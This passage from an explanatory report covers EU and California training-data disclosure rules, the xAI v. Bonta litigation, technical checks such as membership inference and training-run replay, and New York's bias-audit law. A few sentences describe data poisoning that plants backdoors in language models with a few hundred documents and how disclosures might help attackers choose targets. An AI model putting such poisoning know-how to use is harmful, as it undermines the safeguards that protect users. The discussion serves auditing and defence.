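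Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If a provider continues to train the model on new data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, but it will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

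### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers free and paid generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no size threshold and that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. A student who fine-tunes an open model and puts it online as a chatbot may therefore have the same disclosure duty as OpenAI.

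*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" on at least twelve topics, most of which have some counterpart in the European template. The law counts testing and validating a system as training, so developers may also have to describe data they used only to measure a model's performance. The European template does not cover such data.

| Topic in AB 2013 | Closest counterpart in the EU template |
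|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; largest scraped domains |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | One of three size ranges for each type of data |
| Types of data points | General description of content |
| Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | No direct question; measures to respect opt-outs |
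| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes or no for licences from rightsholders |
| Whether the data include personal information | No direct question; description of user data |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content only |
| Period of collection, and whether it continues | Months of web scraping; latest collection date overall |
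| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the names of the models that produced it |

AB 2013 covers more topics than the European template, but the template is more specific about what an adequate answer must contain. The California law does not define how detailed its required high-level summary must be, and the state's attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law also has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

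### What companies have published

Developers have mostly taken "high-level" literally and described their data in general terms. OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems together and, according to Popular AI, groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. It published this information in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, where readers might not expect to find it. Sokhansanj calls both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures high-level and general, OpenAI's "particularly so".

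A developer could have written much of this disclosure without consulting its records. Almost every large language model is trained on public web text, and a collection period of about eight years excludes very little. Under the European template, OpenAI would have to replace "public material" with the names of large datasets and a list of domains.

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built their main model, what it does and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

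The 2025 edition had new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and it included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. It also came out before AB 2013 took effect and only four months after the European duty began, so it is more useful as a baseline for the two laws than as a test of them. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

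### What different readers can learn

The European rules are meant mainly to inform copyright holders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will help them assess how far a provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. This may work for a newspaper, whose website is probably large enough to be on the list of domains. An illustrator's small portfolio site probably won't be listed, and its absence wouldn't show that the provider didn't use it, because the list omits 90% of the domains. If she posts her drawings on a large image-sharing site instead, she may find that site listed but still not know whether the provider kept her drawings. She can learn from OpenAI's California disclosure only that the company used public material.

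The Commission evidently saw this problem, since it recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

A copyright holder may also doubt that a disclosure is complete. In a copyright suit against Meta, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a federal judge said in September 2026 that the likelihood of this "seems rather fanciful to me". Opposing lawyers and a judge examined that disclosure. Most public summaries will get much less scrutiny, although there are technical ways to check some of their claims.

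A summary of the training data can give researchers some ideas about which biases to test for. For example, if it shows that the text is mainly English, an employer that builds a CV-ranking tool on the model has a reason to test the tool on CVs from people whose first language is not English. The summary cannot show whether the tool treats these people worse. It does not give the proportion of text from each source, and even a well-represented group can get poor results if the text about it is hostile. A model card with error rates for each group would be more useful for checking this.

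Security testers probably learn the least from these disclosures. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, and an attacker could put that many on a site far too small to be among the top 10% of domains. For large sites, the template requires only the main domain name, so a code-hosting site would appear as a single entry even if someone had planted text in one of its repositories to get past a model's safeguards. The names of large public datasets are more helpful. If a provider used a dataset that consists of web addresses, a tester can check whether any of those domains changed hands before the provider's latest collection date, though the same information might help an attacker choose a target.

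### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published its short disclosure the next day as a precaution. In January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Its arguments are in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

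The first concerns property. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that this can apply to trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that it protects with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and security drills. The company argues that once a secret is public, its owner has lost the right to exclude others, which is what made it property.

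xAI also argues that it could not have expected such a law. It began developing models in early 2023, a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law reaches back to 2022. Sokhansanj agrees that this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim. It does less for xAI's newer models, since the company released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the law.

The second argument is about free speech, which in American law includes a right not to speak. xAI says AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and favours some viewpoints, because the law exempts security, aviation and defence systems. The outcome depends largely on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Commercial speech normally gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance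 a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, applies to requirements to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information.

Third, xAI calls the law too vague to follow. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and a developer can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) covers his ruling on each claim. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had mostly written about the industry in general. Its complaint did not allege that xAI itself used unique datasets, had an unusual amount of data or cleaned it in a distinctive way. A company therefore has to describe a secret to protect it, but courts often let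 parties file such details confidentially.

xAI came closer to winning on its speech claim. Bernal found that a duty to disclose information directly to the public would normally face strict scrutiny. But he applied intermediate scrutiny because AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since the summaries help people choose between products. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of the likelihood required for an injunction.

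xAI's vagueness claim was its least successful. The company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and under the appeals court's precedents, a list of requirements can be incomplete without being vague.

The order did not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional. It also left open how detailed a summary must be, and whether a developer that builds another company's model into its product must describe the data used to train that model. Bernal found that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

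xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. In its opening brief in May, the company argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from. The judges heard the case on 18 November, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

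If xAI won at this stage, it would get only temporary relief, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could nullify transparency laws already in force elsewhere. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* would cast doubt on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and even ordinary disclosure rules in finance and public health.

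### Secrecy, disclosure and the level of detail

Developers have a reasonable commercial argument for secrecy. Finding good data takes time and money, and a competitor that learns the source can skip the search. xAI gives the example of legal data. Many developers will think of the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source may get a better model, an advantage it loses when the source becomes public. In its reply on appeal, xAI added that even a partial account could tip off its rivals. It also argues that consumers care about how well a model works, so test results would be more useful to them than facts about datasets, which is surely true of most people choosing a chatbot.

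But a model can score well on a test by remembering the answers if the questions were in its training data, a problem known as benchmark contamination. According to a brief by AI researchers and two non-profit groups, summarised by MLex in *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), undisclosed data can conceal this problem, along with personal information and illegal material. Buyers who rely on published scores therefore have a reason to care about the training data, even if they never read a dataset list.

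There is also a democratic argument for disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems that are becoming part of everyday life online, and that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. Businesses that build on these models could also use this information, but they rarely have the bargaining power to get it by contract.

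Developers have the strongest case for keeping secret the proportions in which they mix their sources and the methods they use to select the best data. The European template doesn't require them to disclose either. AB 2013 comes closer to requiring this, because developers must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Developers have the weakest case for withholding simple facts, such as whether they trained on their users' conversations. Competitors can do little with this information, but users may want to know it before typing anything private.

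For everything in between, the level of detail required matters more than the principle. xAI says its disclosure reveals no trade secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without suing. If California accepts summaries like these, it takes almost no property from anyone, but the illustrator still can't find out whether a company used her drawings. If it demands names and quantities, the summaries become more useful, but xAI's constitutional claims become stronger.

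Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by adding a clause to AB 2013 like the one in SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, although companies might overuse it. They could also make the Commission's voluntary recommendation compulsory, so that a provider must tell a rightsholder whether it scraped a given domain. The illustrator could then find out whether her own site was scraped, without competitors getting the full list.

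## Checking a training-data disclosure by technical means

A training-data summary may list data the developer did not use or omit data it did use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that omissions are much harder to find, because a tester has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Omissions are probably also more common, since a company that trained on pirated books has an obvious reason not to mention them.

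Some checks need no access to the model. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a rubric for scoring each field of an EU summary, including for accuracy and consistency with the provider's other documentation. Contradictions are easy to spot, but a provider that lies carefully would make its documents agree. Judging accuracy therefore requires evidence from the model or the developer's records.

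### Membership inference

A tester with access to a model's outputs can try to infer whether a particular text was in its training data, a method called membership inference. A fixed threshold on the model's loss wrongly flags predictable texts, such as standard licence agreements, so stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. One of the strongest is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

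The tester first measures the target model's loss ℓ on a text x. The tester then trains many reference models of the same design on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them see x and half don't. Their losses on x form two distributions, from which the tester calculates

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

Suppose the reference models' losses on a news article average 3.0 if they were trained on it and 3.1 if they weren't. A loss of 3.0 from the target model then suggests that the developer used the article, even though the model's loss might be only 1.5 on a licence agreement that wasn't in its training data. The tester also needs a threshold for Λ, and can set one by running the test on texts that the developer certainly did not use and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

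The false-positive rate matters more than average accuracy because the developer usually hasn't used most of the texts being tested. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, 100 of which the developer used, and the test flags 20% of used articles and 1% of unused ones. It flags 20 used articles and 99 unused ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. The test is still 98.2% accurate, because it correctly clears 9,801 unused articles. A test that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about two flags in three would be correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should report how many used texts a test catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier tests did badly by this measure.

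### How well it works on language models

Several early papers reported good results on large language models, but their test data were flawed. In one test set, WikiMIA, the used texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the unused texts were articles from after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a classifier based only on which words an article contained, without querying a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the used texts, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Similar methods beat the published attacks on seven other test sets.

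The attacks may therefore have been detecting an article's age. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested this for one well-known attack by replacing the older articles with Wikipedia text that the model had never trained on. The attack still labelled the replacements as used, with an AUC of 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "used" text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is chance.

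Membership inference attacks do worse on cleaner data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts from before and after a fixed point in a shuffled training run, which differ only in whether the model has seen them yet. None of the six published attacks it tested was significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems raised that average because they are much easier to detect than other data.

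Most of these attacks don't use reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. To test whether that explained the poor results, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. LiRA clearly beat chance, but under realistic training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were not in the training data, even though half of all the candidates were, a far higher share than a copyright holder could expect in practice.

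*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), gives the most careful measurement so far of how well tests can detect whether a document was used to train a model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the chosen documents inserted. The original model had been trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it was a better reference than any outsider could have. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents that had been used once in training. At these rates, if 5% of the documents tested had been used in training, 17% of the test's flags would be correct, and if only 0.2% had been used, fewer than 1% would be.

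Some texts are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition in training also made texts easier to detect. The test caught 79% of papers used eight times in training, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. The test may therefore detect a widely copied book but miss an essay by a little-known author.

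A developer that wants to hide its data can remove duplicates before training. It can also offer a service that returns only text, which withholds the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and these attacks need those probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test that works without them, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the model on part of the suspect data. Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw model into a product, does not remove the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues post-trained their model, 89% of the average effect remained.

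### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive, not one article. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues propose, combines weak evidence from many texts. The newspaper supplies published articles and comparable texts that it never published. The tester computes several membership scores on half of each set and fits a simple model to learn which scores separate the two sets. The tester then applies that model to the other halves and uses a t-test to check whether the published articles score significantly higher as likely training data than the unpublished texts.

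Maini and colleagues tested this method on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a portion known not to have been used in training. With about 1,000 texts, it correctly identified the training data in every subset at a significance level of 0.1, without false positives. A court would probably want a stricter level, because 0.1 allows one false accusation in ten tests of unused collections even if every assumption holds. Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer texts. They had an 80% chance of detecting use at the 5% level with 13 matched pairs when they used a near-ideal reference model, and with 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model.

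The test's weak point is its comparison set. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which had been used to train the model, and the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because a systematic difference between two kinds of text doesn't average out. The same problem could arise if a newspaper used its unpublished drafts as the comparison set, because they are less polished than its published articles.

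Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can reliably measure the false-positive rate of a membership test on ordinary text for a commercial model. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version with another name, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites mention Harry Potter so often. To measure the false-positive rate properly, someone would have to retrain the model in a world where the books had come out under the other name. This conclusion may be too strict for obscure texts that nobody quotes, but it is convincing for famous ones.

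Results outside controlled settings are mixed. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) applied dataset inference and two related methods to 25 models, mainly to check whether developers had trained on benchmark questions. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One of the methods, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), uses a language model to write the comparison texts when no real ones exist, but it rarely detected anything in benchmark-sized collections.

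*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) also finds that tests on single samples are unreliable and tests on collections are much more informative, and it recommends that providers keep some data out of training for such tests. This would be a very small burden for a provider, but it would only help with datasets the provider admits to having, so it is better suited to confirming a disclosure than to finding omissions.

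### Planting marker texts

A publisher can avoid the comparison problem by planning ahead. It generates, say, 1,000 random-looking strings, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the published string, the chance that this string is among the k lowest-loss strings out of N is at most k/N, or 1% for the ten lowest of 1,000. This holds whatever else is in the training data, as long as the string is meaningless and nobody copies it elsewhere.

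The false-positive rate is therefore known, but the test may still miss a model that did train on the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect strings in the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM only if the strings occurred at least 90 times in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted sequences in books and tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They reached an AUC of 0.75 with long sequences repeated many times.

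Developers routinely delete repeated text, which would remove such markers by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests planting slightly different versions instead, but acknowledges that a developer looking for the markers could still remove them. Markers are inexpensive to add, but they make the text somewhat harder to read and cannot protect anything that crawlers collected before the publisher added them.

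A positive result shows that the publisher's pages reached the model, but they may have come through a public archive such as Common Crawl. The provider need not list the individual sites in such an archive in its EU summary.

### Replaying parts of the training run

An inspector with access to the developer's records can check much more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a "proof-of-training-data" protocol, in which the developer hands over a transcript of the training run containing the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals).

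Before training, the developer computes a hash of every data point d₁, …, dₙ and combines them into one number,

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, ∘ joins strings together and r is a short random number. This number determines both the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily find a second, more respectable dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

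The inspector then checks that the checkpoints match the data. A model's loss is unusually low on data it has just seen, and this effect fades as training continues. For each checkpoint, the inspector samples data that the model supposedly saw just before it and looks for this dip. The inspector also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and retrains the model over any suspicious stretch. If the result differs too much from the developer's next checkpoint, the transcript is false.

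The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training when they use a sample of 1% of the data. Retraining requires additional computation, and the inspector needs hardware that can reproduce the original run. The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although the dip in loss was clearer in larger models.

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training. Sampling the declared data revealed nothing, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining exposed the addition. A developer could still hide a modest amount of data in a few stretches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since a few hundred documents can be enough for either. The protocol also does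 not cover reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, because the data for that stage do not exist in advance.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a similar check for a public data trust, predicts that developers will hesitate to reveal their weights and transcripts. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the data and weights never leave it.

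### Signed records and attested hardware

A signed provenance record is a statement about a file's origin that nobody can alter unnoticed. A photo agency, for example, could compute a file's hash, record the hash, the date and the licence terms in a statement, and sign it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the agency's public key can confirm that the agency made the statement and that the file is unchanged. This takes very little computation, but someone has to maintain the records through every step of cleaning and merging the data. The record does not show that the developer trained on the file, or that it didn't also train on files without records. Nobody has signed a record for most web pages. If the developer signs for them itself, the signature fixes its account at a particular date but adds no independent evidence.

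Attested hardware could connect such records to a model. An attested chip hashes the software it loads and uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a report that this software ran. If the training program also records hashes of its input data and the final weights, the report ties a specific dataset to a specific model, and an inspector can check this link without seeing the data.

The developer could still start from weights it had trained elsewhere, or fine-tune the model afterwards, so the reports must cover every stage. An inspector also cannot tell from the hashes whether a file contains licensed or stolen photographs. Every chip in the training run would need the feature, and the inspector would have to trust both the manufacturer and the training program. A purely cryptographic proof of the computation would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but Choi and colleagues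 considered such proofs impractically slow for large models.

### Which statements can be checked

The available checks differ greatly between the fields of a disclosure.

| Statement | Check from outside | Check with the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used a named public dataset | Dataset inference, if comparable unused data exist | Training transcript |
| It scraped a particular site | The site's server logs; markers planted beforehand | Search of the stored pages |
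| It last collected data on a certain date | Knowledge of later events can cast doubt on it | File dates and crawler logs |
| Amount and types of data | No reliable method | Count of the stored data, compared with the transcript |
| Use of synthetic data or users' conversations | Rarely possible | Inspection of the data and its provenance records |
| Licences and consent | Licensors can confirm their own deals | Contracts and consent forms |
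| It used nothing else | One proven omission refutes it | Transcript, for large omissions only |

Outsiders can test a few specific statements in a disclosure, and they can refute it more easily than they can confirm it. Most fields have to be checked by an inspector who can open the files. An inspector could routinely check the size ranges in the European template and the data-processing steps that California asks about, which are nearly impossible to verify without that access.

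An inspection cannot verify every statement. An inspector can read a consent form but cannot always tell whether the person understood it, or whether the developer deleted an embarrassing dataset before the visit. Shen and colleagues expect that people who know the facts, such as data workers, vendors and consumers, may have to challenge false statements about consent or pay. A former employee with a copy of the file list may be more useful for detecting small omissions than any of the statistical tests.

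## Fairness rules and bias audits

A bias audit compares a model's results for different groups of people to find out whether it treats some worse than others. This comparison is necessary because even a complete and truthful account of the model's training data doesn't show such differences. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits for commercial hiring tools, under Local Law 144. Researchers and state auditors have since examined the law's effects.

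### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer or employment agency in the city may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The tool doesn't have to achieve any particular result, so one that does very poorly in the audit can stay in use, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

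The calculations are in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

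Suppose a CV-screening tool assesses 200 men and 150 women, and advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 22% for women. Men are the most-selected group, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73.

The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race, because a tool can treat women well on average and Black women badly. Applicants whose sex or race is unknown don't count towards the ratios, but the auditor must report how many there were.

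Some tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In one of the department's examples, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". It scores 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

Employers rarely interview half of their applicants, however. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1, a perfect result. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the selection rates are 9% for men and 1% for women. The ratio between those rates is 0.11, which the audit does not measure.

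### The four-fifths guideline

People who read these audits usually look for ratios below 0.8. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*.

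The women's ratio of 0.73 is below 0.8, but a tool with no preference for either sex could produce such a gap by chance. The usual check divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for all applicants, 93/350 or 26.6%. The result is 0.08/0.0477, or about 1.68. If the tool had the same underlying selection rate for men and women, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the tool had advanced three more women, the ratio of the two selection rates would have been 0.80.

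With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.73, but the probability of such a gap by chance would be less than one in a million. Even a small gap can be highly statistically significant in a large sample, such as when a tool advances 30% of 50,000 men and 29% of 50,000 women, for a ratio of 0.97. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and a significance test, which measures how easily chance could explain it, although New York requires only the ratio.

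Ratios are least reliable for small groups. In the department's sample audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. This keeps noisy ratios out of the summary, but it also leaves the smallest groups without a measure of how the tool treats them relative to others.

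### Why one number cannot settle fairness

An impact ratio takes no account of who could actually do the job. Other measures of fairness do, and they can conflict with the ratio and with each other. Call an applicant suitable if they would do the job well. Four quantities then describe how a tool performs for one group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group's applicants who are suitable.
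- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that these quantities always satisfy

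FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The relation follows from counting applicants. Out of every 100 applicants, 100 × p are suitable, and the tool selects 100 × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of unsuitable applicants it selects. Dividing the result by the total number of unsuitable applicants, 100 × (1 − p), gives the false-positive rate.

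Suppose 400 people apply from each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 25%, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable and selected | 160 | 80 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 40 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 40/200 = 20% | 20/300 = 6.7% |
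| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

The employer can reasonably call this tool fair because a suitable applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group, and a selected applicant is equally likely to be suitable. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is three times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.5. To raise that ratio to 0.8, the tool would have to select 160 people from group B. Only 100 of group B's applicants are suitable, so its PPV could be at most 62.5%.

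If the base rates differ between groups, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have equal PPVs, equal false-negative rates and equal false-positive rates all at once, however well it is engineered. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the answer depends on whom a mistake harms. Chouldechova was writing about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant more than a false positive does.

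The base rate may itself be wrong. An employer usually knows only how well the people it hired have done, and it relies on managers' ratings, which may be biased. If managers underrate people from group B, the 25% is too low, and every figure that depends on suitability is wrong too. The impact ratio is a sensible first check because it doesn't require judging who was suitable, but it is a poor basis for a final judgement.

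### Correcting a model and the legal limits

Developers can try to reduce a gap before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the examples. Suppose the 350 applicants above are the training data. If selection had been unrelated to sex, about 40 women would have been selected instead of 33. The developer therefore counts each selected woman as 1.21 people and each selected man as 0.89, and adjusts the weights of the rejected applicants to match. The model then learns from data in which both sexes have the same selection rate. Deleting the column that records sex works less well, since a model can often infer it from hobbies, schools or career breaks.

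During training, the developer can add a penalty to the model's loss L:

total loss = L + λ · |s_men − s_women|

Training then balances accuracy against the gap in selection rates, and the developer chooses the weight λ that sets this balance. After training, the developer can change how the model is used without changing the model itself, for example by setting a lower pass mark for women.

The last method is the simplest and, in American hiring, the most clearly illegal. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate pass marks would also be risky in the European Union, where the Court of Justice has accepted preferences for women who are as qualified as competing men, but not preferences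 that apply automatically.

The two earlier methods are harder to classify. The finished model applies one rule to everyone and need not know anyone's sex, but the developer used data about sex to choose the rule. In the leading American case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared being sued if it used the results. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. But the Court also accepted that, before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all groups. Retraining a model before release looks more like designing a test than like discarding its results.

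The US Justice Department takes a stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government legal advice, argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this reading, an employer that retrains a model to narrow a racial gap in order to comply with the law may be breaking that same law. The legal risk is lower if the employer has another reason for the change. For example, if a model predicts job performance equally well without applicants' postcodes, the employer can drop them because they are useless, and any narrowing of the gap is a welcome side effect.

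### How the New York law has fared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 university students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

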